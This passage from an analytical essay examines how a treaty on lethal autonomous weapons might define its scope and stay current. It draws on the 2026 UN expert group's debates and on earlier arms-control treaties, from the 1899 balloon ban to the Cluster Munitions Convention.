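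The argument readily applies to war. An army could buy a system that is wrong in one case out of ten, add an approval button, and call the result human control. After a bad strike, the army could truthfully say that an officer had approved the target, and the officer would be the one to face the investigation.

Testing, a small search area and a cap on strikes all limit the flawed system, even when the officer is tired. Defenders of oversight therefore overstate her importance when they reply that removing her would leave the system in place without its only check. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as one layer of safety that cannot address all risks. But the officer might respond to the refugees who turn onto the road, which limits set in advance cannot do. The experiments also give some reason to want her there. The Israeli soldiers were most reluctant to follow the machine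 when many civilians would die, and Holbrook's participants were less willing to change their minds when they had first seen civilians than when they had first seen enemies.

Green wants an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable and that there is evidence the proposed oversight works. He does not conclude that algorithms should run without people. For weapons, this requirement seems better than either trusting the officer or removing her. An army could add known false targets to her list, block any strikes on them, and count how many she approves, much as airport scanners show operators images of fictitious weapons. If she approves most of them, the army should not be able to cite her approval as a safeguard. Planting false targets during real operations would be dangerous, so armies would mostly have to do it in exercises, where she is likely to be more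 careful because she is rested and knows her approvals are being counted.

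## Definitions and standards that reach weapons not yet invented

A duty to cap the number of strikes, or to test whether officers notice false targets, applies only to the weapons a treaty covers. The experts have until 2028 to describe those weapons, and armies may still be using the description in 2050. By 2023 the group had already concluded that anyone characterising these weapons must consider how the technology might develop, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). When In den Bosch presented the final set of elements in September 2026, he told delegates that its characterisation of LAWS "seeks to withstand the test of time", according to a United Nations transcript.

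### Rules, standards and open texture

Drafters who wanted to regulate the officer's aircraft, which searches a road for tanks, could write a treaty about winged drones that recognise vehicles with neural networks, but an army could avoid it by using a wheeled robot or a different kind of software. If the treaty covered any weapon that acts without a person, it would also cover homing torpedoes and most anti-aircraft missiles, and few naval powers would sign. The drafters could keep the broad wording and require only "appropriate" care, but the treaty would then stay up to date only because it required nothing definite.

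Lawyers discuss this problem as a choice between rules and standards. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules, whose content lawmakers set before anyone acts, from standards, which get much of their content from a judge or official afterwards. For example, "One strike, then a person must authorise the next" is a rule, while "Take all feasible precautions" is a standard.

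In Kaplow's analysis, a rule costs more to write than a standard, but a standard costs more each time someone has to work out what it requires. If a rule costs an extra *C* to write and saves *s* each time someone applies it, it is worth writing when it will apply to more than *C*/*s* cases. Rules therefore suit conduct that is common and much the same each time, such as firing a ship's gun at missiles. Standards suit rare or varied conduct, so they suit weapons that nobody has built, which could vary widely.

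But Kaplow was writing about legal systems with courts. No court routinely reviews attacks under the CCW, so the army that launched an attack usually decides what the standard required. A standard can govern a weapon invented in 2050 only if someone other than the weapon's owner helps decide what the standard means.

Rules need interpretation too. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated why with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of general words "open texture". He thought better wording could not remove it, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. Whoever applies the rule to the toy car therefore has to choose between keeping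 the park quiet and letting the children play.

Even the cap on strikes is unclear when applied to weapons its drafters didn't foresee. It works well for an aircraft that dives once, but if the aircraft releases forty small drones and each finds its own vehicle, that could count as one strike or forty. Drafters who pictured a single dive never had to decide whether they were limiting explosions or choices of target.

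### Naming functions instead of technologies

The experts mainly relied on describing what a weapon does without specifying how. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) traces the wording through twelve years of talks. A chair's paper from 2021 still referred to "sensors, computers and algorithms", but the draft of June 2026 described a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without its operator stepping in. The draft did not mention drones or artificial intelligence.

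This wording covers the radar-homing munition, a design several decades old that uses simple electronics. A definition based on machine learning would exclude it, along with weapons that use whatever technology replaces machine learning.

The word "combination" also helps because, as Sari points out, the functions may be spread over several components, so an army could not escape the definition by having one aircraft find the tank and another fire at it. A decision-support system would become part of an autonomous weapon if engineers connected its list directly to a gun and removed the officer's approval. But it is hard to tell where the combination ends. In September 2026, many delegates wanted to replace "functionally integrated" with a phrase about components that "operate together". According to a United Nations transcript, South Africa liked this because it covered functions carried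 out with a broader set of systems. On a broad reading, a satellite that supplies pictures to the aircraft would be a component of the weapon.

A text that names no technology may still exclude some weapons if it specifies the kind of harm they cause. In the same debate, some delegations wanted to specify that the weapon engages its target "with lethal force". Belgium feared this would exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons, and Denmark pointed out that IHL has no criterion of lethality. Switzerland suggested "with force" as a compromise. Japan saw no danger in "with lethal force", as long as the text referred to what a weapon can do rather than its effect in a particular use.

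### A weapon with an unused autonomous mode

Japan's proviso became central. Israel had preferred components that operate together "to identify, select and engage", which ties the definition more closely to the components' purpose. The United Kingdom, Norway, Canada and others wanted the word "can". On the evening of 4 September, before the report was adopted, In den Bosch read out the understanding on which the group had proceeded. According to the United Nations transcript, he quoted the words "is capable of". He said that these words govern everything after them. Neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function matters. The group had considered proposals framed in those terms but had not adopted them.

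A navy might buy a close-in gun with an automatic mode and order its crews never to use that mode. If the definition of an autonomous weapon depended on purpose, the navy could say that the gun exists to help human gunners, and outsiders would have trouble disproving it. The purpose could also change in a second if a captain under attack switched the mode on. Under a capability test, the gun would count as an autonomous weapon from the day the mode was installed. This wouldn't in itself make the gun illegal, but any duties to review, test and train would extend to the automatic mode. That is sensible, because a crew is most likely to use the mode for the first time in an emergency.

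The test is harder to apply to software. Suppose a drone has a good camera and a fast processor, but the program that searches for tanks is stored on a server at headquarters. If "capable" refers only to the software on board today, an army can keep its drones outside the definition by not installing the program until a war starts. If it includes anything an update could add, almost every armed drone with a computer is an autonomous weapon. The chair's statement does not settle this. A workable compromise would count any software that the army already holds for that drone.

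The characterisation also has an exception for systems used against a specific target or specific group of targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined. Norway's examples in the debate on 1 September were an enemy vehicle with a particular licence plate and "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road". In den Bosch later explained that the personnel must have determined the group themselves, such as a particular formation. A category within which the system finds its own targets does not qualify.

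So the definition covers the officer's aircraft when she tells it to look for tanks, but not when she sends it after the six tanks that crossed a bridge at noon. The aircraft still has to find those six, possibly in fog and forty minutes later. For this reason Brazil and Norway wanted the exception to require that people also determine the circumstances of the engagement. Singapore objected that people can only anticipate the weather and the enemy's actions, not determine them. China objected to an earlier version that referred to the moment of engagement. It said that armies have had passively activated weapons since the First World War, that their operators can't know when these will go off, and that the change would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition. The understanding on the exception that In den Bosch read out concerns who determined the targets and doesn't address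 how long before the engagement they did so.

### What each verb removes

The definition's scope also depends on the three verbs. The table applies different versions of the definition to the mine, the ship's gun, the radar-homing munition, the lock-on drone and the decision-support system.

| What the system must do without a person | Weapons covered |
|---|---|
| Engage | Mine, gun, munition, and the drone after its link fails |
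| Select and engage | Gun and munition, arguably the mine |
| Identify, select and engage, if "identify" means matching an object to a stored profile | The same |
| Identify, select and engage, if "identify" means working out its own target profile | None |
| Identify, select or engage | All five, if a target list counts as a weapon system |

The experts joined the verbs in their definition with "or" in 2019, but had settled on "and" by December 2025. Requiring a weapon to "select" its target excludes the lock-on drone, because the pilot chose the vehicle. Requiring it to "identify" the target excludes either nothing or everything, depending on what the word means. Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, a report for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes how delegates debating the word in September 2025 discovered that they understood it differently. The ICRC warned that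 on one reading a weapon would have to set its own target profile, which many autonomous weapons cannot do. A proposed definition would have limited "identify" to scanning an area and matching what is there against a profile, but the December draft dropped that definition while still using the word.

Sari found at least five meanings of "identify" in the talks, from detecting that something is there to classifying it legally as a military objective. "Select" is not much clearer. In ordinary English it means choosing among alternatives, but in NATO's targeting doctrine it is a long process in which staff collect candidate targets, check the intelligence, confirm that each target is lawful and rank those that remain. Just before an attack, someone must also confirm that the object is the right one.

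No weapon in service carries out the whole process of selecting a target by itself. In March 2021, a UN panel wrote that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions a year earlier, and described them as having a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari notes that the panel's account does not show that the munition carried out the whole process on board, although some readers thought it did. If "select" meant the whole process, a treaty would cover no existing weapon. The United Kingdom came close to this reading in 2018, when it suggested that the Phalanx gun detects targets by parameters that a person has set but cannot select them by its own reasoning. If "select" means only the last steps, a treaty would cover both the Phalanx and the radar-homing munition.

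Sari excludes mines from the definition because they typically just react, without applying any criteria to discriminate between targets. That is true of a pressure plate, but less true of a mine whose sensors respond to a large mass of steel and not to a cyclist. As fuzes improve, it will be harder to explain why a munition that identifies tanks from the air counts as selecting its targets but a roadside mine that identifies them does not.

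Joining the verbs with "and" also creates a loophole. If the definition covers only weapons that do all three things alone, an army can avoid it by assigning one of them to a person, who may approve whatever the machine proposes. Sari takes this concern seriously but opposes replacing "and" with "or", since that would bring in weapons that only carry out a human choice. He would return to "select and engage", with identification understood as part of selection, and then examine which tasks people perform before activation and which they leave to the system. This is an improvement because "identify" adds nothing useful to the definition, but someone would still have to decide whether an officer who approves 240 targets in a shift is performing a task.

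Varella quotes France as saying that the characterisation "should remain wide reaching", and other governments stressed that including a weapon does not prohibit it, since the prohibitions come later in the text. This is a good answer to concerns about breadth as long as the duties that apply to every covered weapon are light, but governments that expect to own many such weapons will then try to keep those duties light.

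### A definition that states can reopen

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS added a safeguard clause stating that its characterisation of these weapons was "without prejudice to any future understanding" and to possible modification, and that states might also exclude certain types of systems. Türkiye's statement on 4 September relied on such a clause to call the characterisation merely descriptive, which shows that one was still in the text.

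The clause on changing the definition is harmless in a non-binding text and probably helped to secure consensus. In a treaty, it would be a weak way to keep up with technology. If changes require consensus, a government that has just developed a weapon outside the definition can block its inclusion. The clause also mentions exclusions, so states could use it to remove a weapon that had become popular. States would also have to meet to change the definition, and the Review Conference of November 2026 did not get as far as reviewing the convention.

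Austria warned in 2025 that a poor definition adopted for the sake of consensus could "damage the discussions on this topic for decades or even centuries". Centuries seems excessive, but definitions tend to last because later negotiators usually start from words that states have already accepted. If one government reopens those words, every other government can reopen something too.

### Clauses that already apply to new weapons

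A weapon that no definition covers is still subject to law. The Martens clause prevented anyone from arguing that whatever the treaty left out was allowed. Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate, proposed it at The Hague in 1899, when governments could not agree on the status of civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. The GGE on LAWS draft repeated the clause, including its appeal to humanity and public conscience, and named combatants as well as civilians among those it protects.

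Lawyers disagree about how much the Martens Clause adds to existing law. On the narrowest view, it only restates that customary law still applies. Others use it to interpret doubtful rules in favour of the victims of war, and a few think it can by itself prohibit a weapon. The International Court of Justice, in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, called the clause "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology", but did not derive a complete ban on nuclear weapons from it. The clause ensures that distinction and proportionality apply to an aircraft of any design, which hardly anyone disputes. It is a doubtful basis for claiming that an officer must approve each strike.

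Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would be prohibited in some or all circumstances, under the protocol or any other international law that applies to that state. The duty isn't limited to listed technologies, so it applies to an invention as soon as a state starts to develop it. It would also strengthen a new treaty, because a state bound by both would have to test each new weapon against the treaty's requirements. Without such a treaty, a reviewer can apply only existing rules. If none of them requires a person to choose the target, the reviewer can't reject a weapon because no person does so.

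More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye are not. The United States has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. Most parties have never shown that they carry out reviews, and researchers have generally found procedures in fewer than about twenty states. Sari cites review rules or guides from Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Switzerland and the United States, but was looking for definitions of "weapon", not counting the states that conduct reviews. Some countries without a procedure buy their weapons abroad and may rely on the seller's assurances. The protocol does not require parties to publish the results of their reviews.

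Software updates can also change a weapon after its review. Under the December 2025 draft, states should review any modification that significantly changes how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. This is one of the draft's better ideas for future weapons, since a drone that an army updates every month is in a sense a new weapon every month. But the army decides which changes are significant, so twelve small updates could each fall below the threshold and together produce a drone that no lawyer has examined. A treaty could address this by requiring the army to compare each new version with the last one it reviewed, rather than with the previous month's.

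### Old words and new meanings

Courts can also extend a treaty by reading its words in their current sense. The leading case concerns an 1858 treaty under which the San Juan river belongs to Nicaragua, but Costa Rica may navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio". Nicaragua argued that this phrase meant carrying goods. Costa Rica wanted to carry tourists, whom nobody had in mind in 1858.

The International Court of Justice decided in 2009 that the phrase meant "for the purposes of commerce", and that commerce now included carrying paying passengers. It reasoned that states using a generic term in a treaty of unlimited duration must have known its meaning could change, so the court presumes they intended to accept the changes. It still held that the phrase did not cover Costa Rica's police boats.

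"Weapon", "target" and "engage" are also generic terms, and a protocol would normally have no end date, so a court could apply them to machines that nobody imagined in 2028. But the court would need jurisdiction, which the CCW does not grant automatically. A government could also try to rebut the presumption that the terms evolve by pointing to the negotiating record. Drafters who want the terms to evolve should include a sentence in the treaty that says so.

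Without a court to interpret a treaty, its meaning develops mainly through what states say and do. Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to consider later agreements between the parties about a treaty's meaning, and later practice that establishes their agreement. The CCW's parties could use an annual meeting to record that a new type of weapon is covered, if nobody objected. Practice can establish the same thing more slowly. One army's practice is not enough unless the other parties know about it and accept it, though their silence may count as acceptance if the practice is public and calls for a response.

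None of these methods favours a broader treaty over a narrower one. If armies openly used drones that search for targets on their own, called this human control, and drew few protests, a lawyer in 2040 could argue that practice had established that meaning of the term.

### Whether human duties outlast machines

These difficulties make it attractive to regulate the person and define the machine as little as possible. The argument is that an officer's duties stay the same while machines change every few months. She must know what she is attacking, weigh the harm to civilians, and stop if the attack becomes unlawful. Those duties took their present form in 1977, before cruise missiles were common, and nobody had to rewrite them for satellite-guided bombs. A treaty that required her to know who lives along the road would apply equally whether she used an aircraft, a legged robot or a weapon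 not yet invented. It would also depend less on the meaning of "select", because the drafters would be describing people, who will change little by 2050.

The argument is a good one, and it explains why a text that most governments can accept is mainly about people. But it assumes that the word for the human role keeps its meaning, and "control" may not. Gunners on warships once estimated the range and aimed the gun themselves. Mechanical computers took over the calculation before the Second World War, and today nobody thinks that a gunner lacks control because she doesn't do it herself. "Control" came to refer to the tasks that were left. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), argued that a similar but more worrying change happened with air defence systems. Crews gradually lost the information and time they needed for a real decision, while governments went on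 treating these systems as acceptable examples of human control.

The same could happen to the officer. At present she studies pictures of the road, picks the hour and chooses the pattern. Next year a program might suggest the hour, and later the road. Eventually it might propose the whole mission, and she would only press a button. Sari observes that people can in principle delegate each step in selecting a target to a machine. The army would not have to announce at any step that it had given up human control, and each new arrangement would differ only slightly from one that other states had already tolerated.

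Not every such change is a loss. The gunner gave up arithmetic but could still see her target and decide not to fire, whereas the officer would give up the work through which she learns whether firing is justified. Drafters can guard against this by stating what the person must know and be able to do, instead of relying on the word "control". They might require that, before activating a weapon, she knows of the homes in its search area and can refuse without asking permission. Both requirements would mean roughly the same in 2050 as they do now. But by then she may know about the homes only because a program told her, and the drafters would have to decide whether she needs a way to check this without that program.

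## How earlier weapons treaties met later inventions

Since at least 1899, diplomats have been writing treaties for weapons they could not foresee, with mixed results. Such a treaty can fail because its wording doesn't cover a new weapon, or because armies use the weapon even though it is covered. Better drafting can help only with the first problem.

### Balloons and submarines

At The Hague in 1899, governments agreed to a five-year ban on launching "projectiles and explosives from balloons, or by other new methods of a similar nature". This wording, which the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1)* reproduces, would have covered aeroplanes, although nobody had yet flown one. William Crozier, an American delegate, had argued for the time limit because balloons could not be aimed, but later aircraft might be accurate enough to shorten wars. The limit left governments free to use such aircraft once the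 ban expired.

The 1899 ban on discharging projectiles and explosives from balloons ended on 4 September 1905, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*. This was less than two years after the Wright brothers' first flight. Governments renewed the ban in 1907 until the close of a third peace conference, which never met, so the renewed declaration is formally still in force. But aviation had made the great powers more cautious, and only Britain and the United States among them ratified the renewed declaration, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia stayed out.

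The delegates who wanted a permanent ban on attacks from the air in 1907 instead got an addition to the Hague rules on land warfare. Those rules already prohibited attacks on undefended towns, and the conference added the words "by whatever means" to include attacks from the air. Because the wording doesn't mention any particular machine, it applies to drones as well as biplanes. It did little to protect cities in the two world wars, partly because armies could argue that almost any city near a front or with anti-aircraft guns was defended.

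Submarines were already familiar when the naval powers wrote rules for them in the London treaty of 1930, so defining them caused no trouble. The treaty held them to the existing rules for surface warships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first bringing the crew and passengers to safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. The ship's lifeboats counted as safety only if the weather was calm and land or another vessel was near. The powers confirmed these rules in 1936, and 53 states eventually accepted them, according to lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936*.

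A submarine that obeyed the 1936 rules had to surface, where a merchant ship with a single gun could sink it or report its position by radio. It also had no room for a liner's passengers. Germany had accepted the rules, but one of its submarines sank the liner Athenia without warning on the day Britain entered the Second World War. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the rules, but it did not base his sentence on those violations because Britain and the United States had fought in a similar way.

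The submarine rules are a discouraging precedent for requiring that people can always recall a drone. They were humane and clear, but they required navies to give up concealment, the main reason for having submarines. A recall requirement would similarly make an army give up attacks where the enemy jams its radio links, which is where autonomy is most useful. The submarine case shows that governments are likely to abandon such a rule when they are losing ships or ground, though it doesn't show that the rule is wrong.

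### A clause for "other physical principles"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 contains the most deliberate attempt to cover technology that had not yet been invented. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their defences against long-range missiles very small, so that neither could hope to strike first and then block the other's retaliation. Each could defend two areas, with no more than 100 interceptor missiles at each.

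The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty defined an ABM system by its function, as a system to counter strategic missiles or their elements in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. In its letter presenting the treaty to the president, the State Department (1972) explained that the treaty would therefore also prohibit deploying a future system made of other components. Article V also banned developing or testing defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. In Agreed Statement D, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to discuss specific limits if anyone created ABM systems "based on other physical principles".

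In 1983, President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which studied lasers in orbit among other defences. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television in October 1985 that the treaty permitted testing and developing such systems, and only restricted their deployment. The argument for this "broad" reading was roughly as follows:

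1. The list of interceptors, launchers and radars is part of the definition, so an orbiting laser is not an ABM system in the sense of Article V.
2. The ban on testing in Article V therefore does not apply to the laser.
3. Only Agreed Statement D deals with new physical principles, and it requires talks about limits before deployment, not before testing.

Harbour (1989), in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, rejected the first step. The word "currently" would have no purpose if the list were complete. Agreed Statement D also refers to future devices as "ABM systems", which would make no sense if the term covered only 1972 equipment. Harbour called the legal foundation of the broad reading very shaky, and she seems right on the text alone.

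The negotiating history gives the broad reading more support. Paul Nitze, who had negotiated the treaty and was now advising the administration, wrote a secret memorandum, *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, the day after McFarlane's interview. He called the issue legally ambiguous and said the record showed that the Soviet Union had resisted strict controls on future systems and had only reluctantly accepted a limit on deploying them. But he also saw a danger in reading individual sentences in isolation. The United States was accusing the Soviet Union of building an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Another agreed statement exempted radars that track objects in space, and the accusation depended on reading that exemption in light of the whole treaty.

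A special clause for future technology may weaken a treaty's general clauses. Without Agreed Statement D of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, lawyers would have found it harder to claim that Article V did not cover lasers. If a treaty on autonomous weapons includes a similar clause, it should state that the clause does not limit the general definition.

The broad reading had little practical effect. The Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* reported that Gerard Smith, the treaty's chief American negotiator, complained that it would gut the entire agreement, and that many NATO allies objected. Within days the secretary of state, George Shultz, called the new interpretation fully justified but said the programme would keep to the restrictive one. Congress then refused to pay for tests that went beyond the restrictive reading, and in 1993 the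 Clinton administration officially returned to it. The clause survived largely because a legislature controlled the money, a safeguard few treaties have.

Improvements in ordinary missiles caused a different problem. The treaty did not restrict defences against shorter-range missiles, but these defences were becoming fast enough to stop long-range missiles too. According to the Clinton Administration's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (1994), both sides had knowingly left the line between the two kinds of defence undefined in 1972. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* describes the line they drew in 1997. Interceptors slower than three kilometres a second would be free of the treaty's limits if nobody tested them against targets that flew faster than five kilometres a second or had ranges above 3,500 kilometres. For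 faster interceptors, each country would still have to decide for itself whether it was complying. The agreements had still not come into force when the treaty ended.

The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it left in June 2002. Days later it broke ground in Alaska for a missile defence test site that the treaty had banned, as Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* notes. The site was for ground-launched interceptor missiles, a technology that the drafters knew well in 1972. The treaty ended because one party wanted a weapon that the text plainly covered, not because of a dispute about lasers.

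### When a drone counts as a cruise missile

The argument over the ABM Treaty affected the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Senator Sam Nunn, who had attacked the broad reading of the ABM Treaty, wanted assurance that the INF ban also covered weapons not yet developed. In May 1988 American and Soviet negotiators signed an additional document to guarantee this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *All INF Treaty Verification Snags Settled, Senate Told*. The Senate also made it a condition of its consent that no later president could reinterpret the treaty in a way that contradicted what officials had told senators.

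The treaty text published by the Reagan Library (1987) defines a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that sustains flight through the use of aerodynamic lift" for most of its path. The ban covered ground-launched cruise missiles that deliver weapons. In 1987 that meant a small jet with a warhead in its nose, but the wording also fits an armed drone.

In July 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a missile forbidden by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The Russian foreign ministry replied that American armed drones counted as ground-based cruise missiles under the treaty. Its examples were the Reaper and the Avenger, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2018). The American government answered that these drones, unlike missiles, return and can be used again.

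Russia's claim was convenient but not absurd. A Reaper has no pilot on board, flies on wings and carries weapons, and the treaty's definition does not require a cruise missile to destroy itself. The best American argument is probably that a drone that takes off from a runway is not "ground-launched" in the treaty's sense, and that neither government meant to ban reusable aircraft. The drafters had defined a missile by what it does, and their definition covered an invention that one party did not want covered. Nobody had the authority to settle the question. The long-range attack drones now used in the war in Ukraine would have been a clearer case, since they take off from racks on the ground and fly one way, but the treaty had ended before they were used there.

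The INF Treaty's range limits also left a gap, because the treaty counted a new ballistic missile's range as the longest distance anyone had tested it to. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that Russia's RS-26 flew about 5,800 kilometres in a successful test in May 2012, which put it outside the treaty. It flew only about 2,050 kilometres in each of two later tests. American senators had asked about this possibility in 1988, and officials had admitted that the treaty allowed it. An army could get around a cap on autonomous strikes in the same way if the cap applied only to the mode in which the army had first tested a weapon.

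The INF Treaty ended in 2019 over an ordinary ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, rather than over drones or the RS-26. The United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with this missile. If it had the range that the United States claimed, it was exactly the kind of weapon the treaty banned. Russia denied the violation, and the United States withdrew.

### Bans defined by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, counts all toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons, whether or not the treaty lists them, unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection, and their types and quantities fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. It allows a waterworks to store chlorine, but makes chlorine a chemical weapon when a helicopter drops it in a barrel. Investigators concluded that Syria's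 air force had used chlorine this way.

The convention also has lists, called schedules, which mainly determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may examine. They did not contain the Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet scientists had developed in secret. When attackers used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, the criterion already made it illegal, but its absence from the schedules affected monitoring. In November 2019, the parties adopted two proposals to add Novichok agents and some other chemicals, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and the other from Russia. These were the first additions in the convention's history, and they took effect in June 2020.

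A treaty that defines a weapon by its purpose is weakest in its exceptions. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, permits chemicals for law enforcement. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage crisis, and more than 120 hostages died. The parties did not decide until 2021 that spraying such chemicals into the air is not legitimate law enforcement, and they had to vote because Russia and others opposed the decision.

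The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 uses a similar test. It bans biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" if their types and quantities have no peaceful justification. Governments signed it a year before Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that bacteria could copy genes spliced into them from other organisms. Review conferences have repeatedly declared that the ban covers artificially created or altered agents. The parties have thus agreed on the treaty's meaning without amending it, and no government today seriously argues that engineered viruses fall outside the ban.

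The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for most of the next two decades. Its scientists used new genetic techniques. The convention's wording covered everything they made, but it did not stop a government that was determined to build such weapons.

This kind of definition is hard to transfer to autonomous weapons. Toxic substances have thousands of peaceful uses in chemistry, so a test of purpose can separate those from the use that everyone has agreed to ban. An autonomous weapon is always meant for fighting, and no majority of governments wants to ban all of them. In September 2026 the experts chose to define these systems by their capability rather than their intended purpose, so a purpose test can't be the model for the definition. It is more useful for the ban on targeting people, because a treaty could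 prohibit any target profile intended to represent a person, whatever the sensor measures.

### Blinding lasers and cluster munitions

In October 1995, the parties to the CCW adopted Protocol IV, which bans blinding laser weapons. Hardly anyone had used such weapons, but by the early 1990s the American army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes as well as optical sights, and a Chinese company was offering a portable blinding laser for sale. The ICRC had gathered experts to study the injuries, and Sweden pressed for a ban. The Pentagon cancelled its laser the same month the parties adopted the protocol. Campaigners often cite the protocol as proof that governments can ban a weapon before armies depend on it, and can do so by consensus.

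To get a ban on blinding lasers, its supporters had to accept a narrow one. It covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to eyes with ordinary glasses. Permanent blindness means vision worse than 20/200 with no prospect of recovery, so a laser that dazzles a soldier for a minute is legal. So is one that an army aims at a tank's sights, even if it blinds the gunner looking through them. Armies kept nearly all the lasers they wanted, including rangefinders and devices that guide bombs. The weapon they gave up was far less valuable to them than autonomous drones are, because it does little more than a rifle can and provokes strong public disgust.

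The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, a treaty made outside the CCW, has a more technical boundary. Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs, and those that fail to explode kill civilians for years. The convention exempts a munition if it meets five criteria together:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and engage a single target object;
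- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it if self-destruction fails.

The German SMArt 155 artillery shell qualifies. It releases two submunitions, which descend by parachute, scan the ground with heat sensors and radar, and fire at a vehicle that resembles a tank. The American CBU-105 bomb works similarly but does not qualify, because it releases forty warheads.

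The criteria favour autonomy, because the drafters in 2008 treated a submunition that finds its own target as more humane than one that explodes wherever it lands. That was reasonable for the problem of unexploded bombs, but it means that a treaty humanitarian campaigners fought for encourages a simple kind of autonomous weapon. The criteria may also apply to missiles that release small explosive drones, which the drafters probably never pictured. A lawyer could argue that a missile releasing twelve such drones was a cluster munition, because the convention covers any munition that releases explosive submunitions under 20 kilograms each. The same missile with eight drones could be exempt if the drones met the other four criteria.

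### Five ways to update a treaty

| Method | An example | In the CCW |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the text | In 2001 the CCW's parties extended the convention to civil wars | Needs consensus, and binds only states that then accept the amendment |
| Adding a protocol | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Needs consensus, and states may decline to join |
| A simplified change to an annex | Novichok agents, 2019 | No such procedure exists |
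| A scientific advisory body | The board that advises the chemical weapons organisation | None exists, and creating one would need consensus |
| Periodic review | Declarations on new biology | Every five years, but any state can block the agenda or the conclusions |

The procedure for changing the chemical schedules shows how a treaty can make updates easier without changing its core provisions. A party sends a proposal to the organisation's director-general, who evaluates it, and the executive council then makes a recommendation. If the council recommends the change and no party objects within 90 days, the change counts as approved. If a party objects, the conference of all parties decides, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. Governments accept this procedure for technical lists because it leaves the definition of a chemical weapon unchanged.

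A protocol on autonomous weapons could copy the procedure. The main text would state the duties, and an annex would cover details that change quickly, such as test methods and which software updates require a new legal review. The CCW's parties would need consensus only once, in 2028, to adopt a protocol that lets its members change the annex by vote. Governments that value their veto would probably refuse. They might accept a protocol that lets a state opt out of a change, but armies would then follow different versions of the annex.

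An advisory body is less threatening to governments because it cannot change their obligations. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a board of 25 independent scientists who report on developments such as new production methods. A similar board for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could tell governments which weapons had started to change their own targets or parameters. Its value would depend on whether independent experts could choose what to study. If each study required consensus among governments, a state could block the study of a weapon it was building.

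The consensus rule can prevent even discussion. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons covers munitions "primarily designed" to burn, so it arguably excludes white phosphorus shells, which armies say they use for smoke. Governments have asked for years to discuss this gap formally, but Russia and others have blocked them. Before the November 2026 conference, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch complained that states were "weaponizing the consensus-based decision-making" (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

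But the veto can also stop weak rules. In 2011, the United States and other military powers supported a CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About fifty governments, mostly members of the stronger 2008 convention, opposed it because they feared it would legitimise newer cluster munitions. Supporters of a strong treaty on autonomous weapons may likewise have to decide in 2028 whether to block a weak one.

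### A treaty made outside the CCW

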